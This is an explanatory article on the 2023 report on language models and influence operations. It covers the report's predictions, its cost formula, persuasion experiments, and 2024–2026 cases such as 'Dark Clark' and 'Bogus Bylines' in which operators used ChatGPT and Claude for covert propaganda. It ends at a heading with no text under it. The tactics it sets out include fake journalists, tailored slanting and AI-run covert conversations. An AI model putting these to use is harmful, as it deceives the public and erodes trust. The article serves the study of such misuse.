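# The 2023 report by OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory on language models and influence operations

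## What was the report, and what did it set out to answer?

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* is a research report on how AI systems that write text might change covert propaganda, and what governments, companies and others could do about it. Josh A. Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova wrote the report and posted it on 10 January 2023. It was a joint project of OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models and ChatGPT; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University; and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a small university team that studied the abuse of social media.

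The authors asked how language models might change influence operations and what could reduce the threat. The second question takes up more of the report. The longest part of that discussion covers fourteen possible countermeasures, which the authors sort by the stage at which each would interrupt the path from an AI model to a reader's beliefs.

The researchers deliberately wrote the report before there was a confirmed case of a language model being used in an influence operation. ChatGPT had only just become famous, and CyberScoop, in *Researchers: Large language models will revolutionize digital propaganda campaigns*, found no evidence of such use at the time. Goldstein told the news site that the authors did not want to wait for large-scale use before thinking about countermeasures. They could draw on experiments and a long record of campaigns run by humans.

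### What an influence operation is

The authors define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. This is broader than "disinformation" because the message can be true, so long as somebody hides who is behind it or otherwise deceives the audience. Anyone can sponsor such an operation. Foreign governments get most of the attention, but the authors also point to Brazil, where in 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that it linked to staff of President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons.

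Most people in the field start from the example of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), this Kremlin-backed organisation led Russia's attempt to sow discord in American society and influence the 2016 presidential election. Its staff ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and they wrote directly to members of both communities. The signs that such an account is fake are often small, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where an American would type an apostrophe.

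An influence operation's content can do harm by persuading people of something, hardening what they already think, or just distracting them. Quality matters much less for distraction, because a propagandist who wants to bury an awkward story only has to put out enough other material. These effects are hard to measure. In one of the clearer cases, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook in 2016 to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have taken place otherwise. The report also cites the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that blamed the US government for creating HIV, and a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed the claim. That figure is weaker evidence than the Houston protests, since people could have come to distrust the government for reasons unrelated to the Soviet campaign.

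The measured effect of influence operations is often close to nothing. The authors cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial effect of interacting with IRA accounts on political attitudes. CyberScoop noted that another study, released the same week as the report, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the IRA's 2016 Twitter messages and changes in attitudes or voting. Goldstein warned against "threat inflation", since a tool can be useful to propagandists even if not every operation that uses it has a big effect.

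The other kind of harm is to trust, and it can happen even if nobody believes the message. People who know that fake accounts exist may start to doubt real ones. A campaign can therefore do damage even after a platform has caught it, perhaps partly because of the publicity. The report cites experiments in which teaching people about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) made them more likely to mistake real videos for fakes. It also describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a true and embarrassing story as fabricated. When a society has little trust, its members have more trouble acting together in a crisis, and propagandists can work more easily.

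### Language models, and who could use them in 2022

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to an input. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in real documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the best-known model of the period, on about 570 gigabytes of filtered text. The same model can do many different tasks, such as summarising an article, holding a conversation or writing a tweet in the voice of an angry voter.

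Training a leading model from scratch cost at least tens of millions of dollars in 2022, but prices were falling fast. GPT-3 had cost millions in 2020, and two years later the company MosaicML trained a model of the same level for under $500,000.

For most users, a cheaper option was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to fit it to a task. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan and had it post there. It made more than 30,000 posts, and most of the board's users took it for one of their own. Anyone with a collection of old propaganda could in principle fine-tune a model on it in the same way. The authors thought this kind of work was beyond most individuals at the time, but within reach of any state and many companies.

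This is why access matters so much to the argument. The authors distinguish three arrangements:

- A *private* model stays inside the organisation that built it.
- A *restricted* model is open to outsiders on conditions. Usually this means API access (from "application programming interface"): users send requests to the developer's servers and get text back, while the developer can log, limit or end the use. Meta did it differently with its model OPT-175B, giving researchers actual copies under a licence that banned military and surveillance uses.
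- A *fully public* model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. The usual name today is an open-weight model.

The authors listed twelve leading models as of September 2022. Three of them show the range. The second-to-last column gives the computation used in training, in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). The authors used training computation as a rough stand-in for capability.

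| Model (2022 or earlier) | Developer | Parameters | Training computation | Access in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Private |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.0 × 10⁸ | API |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 175 billion | 6.0 × 10⁸ | Fully public |

The most computation used to train a private model was about four times the most used to train a public one. BLOOM, a public model, was trained with twice as much as GPT-3, so public models were not far behind what OpenAI was selling. The authors thought the gap might soon narrow if more developers released their models or somebody leaked one.

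All of this is now out of date. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open-weight model from China with 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as BLOOM. That somewhat overstates the difference, because only 104 billion of them are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Performance is the better measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag of a newer Kimi model at 93 days in early December. Anyone with the hardware can now do what a propagandist could do through an API in 2022, with better results and without being observed.

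### How the authors worked

The project took more than a year. Its central event was an October 2021 workshop of 30 disinformation researchers, machine learning experts and policy analysts, with a white paper as the basis for discussion. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, their summary for Stanford, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues call the report "far from the final word" and say they hope to set an agenda for research. They do not present the report as a consensus.

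The report deliberately brought together propaganda researchers, who tended not to know what the next model would be able to do, and model developers, who often had little idea how a troll operation works day to day. Goldstein had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory before he joined CSET, and Sastry did policy research at OpenAI.

The Observatory has since shrunk. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in 2024 that the Observatory was winding down after attacks from House Republicans, and that DiResta, its research director, had left when her contract was not renewed. Stanford denied dismantling it under outside pressure but conceded that its founding grants would soon run out.

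The authors also had an earlier experiment to build on. In May 2021 Musser and Sedova, with their CSET colleagues Ben Buchanan and Andrew Lohn, had published CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of what GPT-3 could contribute to a disinformation campaign. The model was not yet publicly available, and the four had free access to it for the research. They tried it on six tasks:

- *Reiteration*: writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. GPT-3 excelled at this with little human help.
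- *Elaboration*: growing a headline into a story that fits a given worldview. It did well, and fine-tuning made the results consistent.
- *Manipulation*: rewriting a news article so that it leans another way. It did reasonably well, in what the researchers admitted was a small test.
- *Seeding*: inventing new conspiracy narratives. It easily copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond.
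- *Wedging*: writing messages to divide people by race, religion or other group. A person working with the model could produce credible ones in minutes.
- *Persuasion*: changing people's minds on a policy. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

The last result is striking, but humans picked the messages, so it measures a person and a machine working together. Changing an answer to a survey question also falls well short of a lasting change of mind. The researchers were mostly interested in that partnership, which they called a human-machine team. They did not think GPT-3 could replace everyone in a disinformation operation. As Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported, they judged that no autonomous system of the day could do all of the IRA's work.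 But they treated their findings as a low estimate, since a real adversary would have more money and fewer scruples. They also thought it more promising to target a campaign's infrastructure, such as its fake accounts, than to work out whether a machine had written the text.

That study was about what one model could write. The 2023 authors largely took the writing ability as given and asked who would use it, how their methods would change, and where in the process someone could step in.

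### What the authors left out

The report covers only text, because images and video had already received plenty of attention, AI-written text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to text models was spreading quickly. It also leaves out censorship, surveillance and other ways in which states control information. It describes tactics that many actors could use, but it does not study any particular government or group, or estimate whether, say, Russia or Iran would use them. This is a real limit, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to carry it out and how capable they already are. The authors acknowledge this and leave it to later research.

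The authors describe the report as "inherently speculative". Their scenarios are "possibilities rather than inevitabilities", which makes them hard to score afterwards, although some of their judgements about what is *likely* are firm enough to check. They don't recommend any countermeasure. OpenAI's announcement also says that they offer questions about each measure's feasibility, side effects and impact, without endorsing or rating any of them.

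They also warn that their own backgrounds may bias them, since several of them worked for AI developers and they did not represent many of the communities that such operations might target. The ties to developers matter because OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, so it had a commercial stake in how people compared API access with open release, and in any rules that governments might impose on developers. That is no reason to dismiss the analysis. The authors acknowledged the limits of API access, since they expected propagandists to turn to open alternatives even if the most advanced systems were available only through an API.

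The report ends with five conclusions:

1. Language models are likely to have a significant effect on influence operations.
2. No single measure will solve the problem of AI-generated disinformation.
3. Responding to the threat will take new institutions and more coordination, for example between AI providers and social media platforms.
4. Measures that reduce the supply of misleading content without reducing the demand for it are only partial solutions.
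5. Researchers need to learn more, both about the threat and about whether the proposed countermeasures are feasible.

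## Why did the authors expect language models to help propagandists?

The authors thought that language models would make propaganda cheaper to write, and that this would change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. They sorted these effects using the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François set out in 2019. It divides a campaign into actors (who is really behind it), behavior (the techniques, such as automated posting) and content (the posts and stories). Analysts look at all three because a campaign can be genuine in one respect and deceptive in another. For example, real activists may use automated accounts to look more numerous than they are.

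In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* the authors predict seven changes: two in actors, three in behavior and two in content.

### The seven predicted changes

The authors expected lower costs to bring in more propagandists, and more kinds of them. A campaign needs fake people with believable histories and a steady supply of posts in the right language. These requirements used to keep out groups without money or good writers. The authors pointed to two people who had each already posted text from a language model while working alone. One was the researcher behind GPT-4chan, a project in which a model posted on 4chan. The other was a student at Harvard Medical School. When Idaho asked the public in October 2019 to comment on a proposed change to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, the student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a weaker predecessor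 of GPT-3. Volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

The authors also expected firms that sell influence to become more important. Politicians and governments already hired marketing and PR companies for this work, and a company that automates its writing gains an advantage over its rivals. Hiring a firm also gets around limits on access to language models, because an AI developer has little reason to turn away a marketing agency that also does plenty of legitimate work.

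The most basic change in behavior is scale, because a model can replace the writer or let a person produce far more by editing its output. Existing tactics should get cheaper too. Operators often test a message on one platform before spreading it on others, and a model lets them test many more versions. It would also let them flood officials with letters that don't repeat each other, unlike the falsified, repetitive comments that made up much of the public response to the US Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally) in 2017.

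The authors cite a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, who sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of them and students wrote the rest. On some topics legislators replied to GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others the reply rates were indistinguishable. Replies don't show how legislators would vote, but a legislator who judged local opinion by these emails would have been misled.

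Some tactics would be new, because a model can write for one reader at a time. A propagandist could produce a different article for every combination of age, region and politics, or run chatbots that argue with people individually. The authors were unsure whether tailoring articles would be worthwhile, since that depends on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than a single good one. They had more confidence in chatbots, partly because an earlier study had found that one could make people more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

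They expected the content of propaganda to become more credible and persuasive, especially when the propagandists don't know the target's language or culture well. They also thought that models could make long articles less risky. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, published work by invented journalists and placed some of it in real publications. The deception failed when the "journalists" began to plagiarise each other and an editor started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the freelancers investigated their employer and exposed it. Operators with a language model don't need to plagiarise or hire freelancers.

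The last prediction was that propaganda would be harder to discover. Platforms and researchers had caught many networks of automated accounts through copypasta, the same text posted repeatedly. A model can word one message in many ways, which removes that clue, but investigators can still look at how the accounts behave.

### The cost argument

The authors backed up the claim about cost with a short calculation, which Musser expanded in a separate study. It compares a campaign whose staff write every post with one whose staff only review what a model has written. The symbols are:

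- *n*, the number of usable posts the campaign needs
- *w*, the hourly wage
- *Lₕ*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- *Lᵣ*, the number of AI-written posts a person can review in an hour
- *p*, the share of the model's outputs that are good enough to use
- *c*, the cost of generating one output, including a share of any training costs

Human writers need *n*/*Lₕ* hours, so their campaign costs *n*·*w*/*Lₕ*. The AI campaign must generate *n*/*p* outputs to get *n* usable ones. Each output costs *c* to generate and *w*/*Lᵣ* to review, so the total is (*n*/*p*)(*w*/*Lᵣ* + *c*).

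If the propagandist uses a public model, or uses the same model for many campaigns, *c* is close to the price of the electricity and the authors treat it as negligible. The AI campaign is then cheaper if (*n*/*p*)(*w*/*Lᵣ*) is less than *n*·*w*/*Lₕ*. Cancelling *n* and *w* and rearranging gives

*Lᵣ*/*Lₕ* > 1/*p*

The right-hand side is the average number of outputs a person must review to find a usable one. If one output in five is usable, AI saves money as long as a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not hard with tweets.

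The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. The campaign needs 10,000 posts and pays $20 an hour. A person can write 5 posts or review 50 in an hour.

| | Outputs needed | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | None | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| AI, 20% of outputs usable | 50,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| AI, 95% of outputs usable | About 10,500 | About 210 | About $4,200 |

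In this example, even a poor model halves the cost, and a good one cuts it by almost nine-tenths. Because the wage drops out of the inequality, a nearly free model is the cheaper choice for a troll farm in a poor country as well as in a rich one. Wages matter again once generating text costs something. With 20% of outputs usable, the AI campaign stays cheaper as long as each output costs less than 40 cents, but at a wage of $2 an hour the limit falls to 4 cents. Training a model for a single campaign would far exceed either limit, since $500,000 spread over 50,000 outputs is $10 each. An operator who only wants volume can skip the review and pay almost nothing.

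The calculation covers only writing, so it leaves out fake accounts, getting the posts in front of people, and whether those people care. It also assumes that a usable AI post is worth as much as a human one, an assumption researchers can test.

### Can AI-written text change minds?

Goldstein had begun testing this before the report came out, and the report cites the results as a working paper. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six real articles from covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each article's topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and kept three of the results. In December 2021 they showed each of 8,221 American adults articles on two of the topics, then asked whether they agreed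 with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim about it. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. A little human help closed most of the gap. Agreement rose to 45.6% when the researchers dropped two of the eighteen articles for failing to make the intended point, and to 46.4% when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and examples. It reached 52.7%, above the original, with better instructions and only the best article on each topic. That last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers knew from the survey which articles had worked best.

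The comparison between GPT-3 and the real propagandists is more informative than the size of the effect, because people answered in the same survey in which they read the articles, and many probably had no firm view on Syrian oil or Saudi border funding. But the experiment does suggest that a 20% success rate is pessimistic. After a filter for length, sixteen of GPT-3's eighteen articles made the intended point, and GPT-3 was already more than a year old.

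Later researchers studied persuasion through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations moved opinion more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

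Tailoring messages to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried giving models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method gained more than one point. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made some models less accurate, though that would be unlikely to deter a propagandist. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

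Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters who spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her.

By 2026, AI was outperforming people who persuade professionally or competitively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human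 length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So in conversation, being able to produce so much cheap text so quickly makes AI more persuasive, an effect the cost formula does not capture.

The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

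A propagandist may care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. Mobilising sympathisers is closer than changing minds to what the Internet Research Agency did in Houston in 2016, when it presumably brought out people who already held strong views.

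### Was writing ever the hard part?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Outside a survey, a propagandist has to find an audience first, and sceptics rely largely on this point. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality or personalisation of misinformation are overblown.

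The critics argue that false and slanted material was already plentiful. Most people see little of it, and the minority who want it already have more than they can read, so most of any extra supply goes unread. The 2023 report cites a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. Better writing may not help much either, since polish can make a post seem less authentic. A model can also personalise a message for a particular voter, but it doesn't improve the systems that deliver the message. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, targeted messages also have little effect on most recipients because they aren't paying attention. Simon and Altay later reached the same conclusion about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

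*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the related argument that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as how far it moves each of them. The number of viewers varies far more from one post to the next than persuasiveness does, so a propagandist might gain more from a popular account than from a better writer.

Rough cost estimates support this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that running a model for one persuasive conversation costs about five cents. Getting a voter to have that conversation through Prolific, a platform that recruits people for surveys, costs about $2.39 in all, so running the model accounts for about 2% of the total. For comparison, the study estimates that ordinary campaign messages cost about $100 per persuaded voter, assuming that a thousand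 views cost $50 and that one person in every two thousand is persuaded.

The best reply is that some propagandists were short of good text, even if text in general was not scarce. The Inside Syria Media Center failed because its operators could not write enough original articles. Goldstein and colleagues add that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on what the sceptics say is scarce, such as convincing fake accounts and websites. According to *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study of a state-backed news site, AI tools helped the site's operators publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Demand also hardly matters when the target has to take in whatever it is sent, as a government agency does when it asks for public comments.

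The sceptics are probably right about mass persuasion through ordinary posts. The savings in the cost formula don't bring a propagandist a larger audience, and an operation that halves its writing costs may still be ignored. The authors' case is stronger where writing was the obstacle, as it was for small groups, operators working in a foreign language, and anyone producing long articles or holding conversations.

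### What the authors did not know

The authors expected models to become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to run. How much this would help propagandists depended on what the authors called "critical unknowns".

The authors did not know whether general research would make language models persuasive as a by-product. It did, since the models that outperformed the debaters were ordinary commercial ones working from written instructions.

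The authors also did not know whether propagandists would do better with specialised models. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 partly answer this. They trained one model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. They then had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, write at least twelve replies at every turn, and used the first model to choose the best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained much less from the same method. Specialisation therefore looks most useful to someone who wants to avoid a developer's monitoring, provided they can collect that many conversations.

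The authors also did not know whether states would build their own models for propaganda. If a campaign only needs short posts, a state has little to gain from a better model than the ones already available. They were also unsure whether governments or industries would come to treat AI propaganda as unacceptable, as most states treat the use of nuclear weapons. They saw a small early sign of this in an open letter in which AI researchers condemned GPT-4chan.

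The last unknown was when free, easy tools would arrive. Making a realistic fake face once took technical skill, but after websites began to offer them at a click, fake profile pictures became common in influence operations. For text, the authors wrote that in 2022 no free online tool could produce state-of-the-art writing of any kind at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six weeks before the report came out and, as Goldstein told VentureBeat, after the authors had drafted most of it. Anyone who could type a request could now get a slanted article or a batch of posts for free.

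## What have propagandists done with language models since, and how were they found?

By the end of 2023 propagandists were using language models in real campaigns. The first collection of cases from an AI developer, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the company's services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* quoted OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that every operation had mixed AI output with human work and that AI did not solve the main problem, distribution. OpenAI has since published several more collections, as has Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alone describes nine influence operations.

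### The October 2026 cases

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the furthest-reaching campaign the company had caught so far, and a second that got into the news in a different way.

People in Russia ran the first, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark". They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and sometimes to influence local politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI usually saw them using ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior rather than material for the campaign.

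Those reports described a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the operators discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire. The staff in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote most of the centre's material themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

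The operators did use ChatGPT for some fakes, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which came out during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

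NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the operators' own account of the fake that spread furthest. They said they used an email to pose as a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian independence leader of the Second World War era, and many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the school events, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

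The operators had reason to exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found they had taken credit for events they did not cause. But the press reports and the politician's reaction are public.

The second operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names, mostly on the US–Iran war. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts that a small Florida newspaper ran an opinion column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins". The British site Middle East Monitor published at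 least 21 articles by four of them. Hoskins also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can post without review.

This is very close to what the 2023 authors expected. With ChatGPT, the Iranians didn't need to plagiarise the way the Inside Syria Media Center's invented journalists did. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. Dark Clark fits the forecast less well. The authors thought language models would make it unnecessary to hire unwitting freelancers, but the Russians still hired unwitting researchers.

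### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4 on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Nimmo published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020, and Anthropic uses it too. The definitions below are from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*.

| Category | What it takes | An operation rated at this level in 2026 |
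|---|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | Tweets written in batches of 50 to praise a Kenyan minister |
| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank promoted from Russia |
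| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

The Polish politician's response put Dark Clark in Category Five. Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks get above Category Two.

OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. Established outlets already have the followers and reputation that new fake accounts lack. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the same operators' social media comments got few likes or replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes an earlier operation in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others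 from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting accounts probably explained much of the difference. These findings support the sceptics who argued that finding an audience is harder than writing.

But the ratings probably exaggerate the gap. Publication in a news outlet can put a campaign in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads the article, and the Iranian articles often drew little reaction. The scale also works poorly for operations aimed at a handful of people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for other operations.

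Two Chinese campaigns show how little fake accounts may achieve by themselves. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of users, probably staff of a private technology company working for provincial governments, who posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Another group posted cartoons attacking US tariffs, and told ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI is not neutral here, because it raises money to build data centres in the US. OpenAI did not claim, however, that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to data centres.

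### Evidence from outside OpenAI

*Generative propaganda* has the best measurement of what AI adds to a real campaign. Morgan Wack and three colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-linked news site that BBC journalists and Clemson researchers exposed in December 2023. The articles came from before and after the site's operators began using AI tools. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The researchers also ran a survey experiment and found that the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Unlike the developers' case studies, this study has a baseline, but it covers only one site and cannot rule out that the site's sponsors also spent more money at the same time.

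Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a service that sold influence to clients in several countries. The service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political personality. It used Claude to write their comments and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred a long, moderate presence to brief attention.

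In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, as evidence of an AI propaganda campaign linked to the Chinese government. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) calls the campaign's scale and precision unprecedented. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy was building, but much weaker evidence of whether it worked.

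### How the seven predictions have fared

The prediction about hired firms has held up best. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency whose campaigns differed in their politics. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections that included about a thousand fake X accounts. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm probably ran Bogus Bylines, and OpenAI (2025) suspected the same of "Stop News", a Russian campaign whose operators also wrote adverts for unlicensed gambling. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

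Propagandists have also become more varied, as the authors expected. One person in a rural district of Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The person asked for stories simple enough for villagers to understand. The published cases cannot show whether there are more propagandists in total, because nobody knows how many cases the developers leave out.

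Campaigns have grown in scale. DCWeekly doubled its output, and LKM's sites published more than 8,900 articles in about 20 languages. But most of the campaigns Anthropic found drew little visible response from readers.

Existing methods have become more efficient, though much of the gain has been in office work. A Russian speaker who ran a radio operation in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president. Claude also wrote the criteria the operators used to score the staff's articles and recommended whom to dismiss. There is less evidence of cross-platform message testing, the example given in the 2023 report. One of the Chinese groups planned to test topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, but the plan doesn't show that the tests took place.

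Two new tactics, personalised content and live conversation, closely match the predictions. LKM's network rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and the Malaysian platform used census and voter data to tailor its targeting to each of 222 constituencies. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the man's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Conversation may be the tactic to worry about most, given how well AI persuades in experiments, but no one has measured whether these conversations changed anyone's mind.

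The evidence on quality is mixed. The Iranian articles were good enough for real editors, but DCWeekly's were only as persuasive as before. According to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), the analytics company Graphika studied nine established state-sponsored and other large campaigns and found that all of them had adopted generative AI, often with poor results. The operators behind the International Burke Institute's website used ChatGPT only to promote the site. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) looked at 36 articles there and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the nickname of a German coalition.

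The prediction that propaganda would be harder to discover is the hardest to check, because undiscovered operations can't be counted. The operators who were caught often made old mistakes. On 11 September 2025, for example, LKM's supposedly independent sites effectively used copypasta, publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

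### How investigators found them

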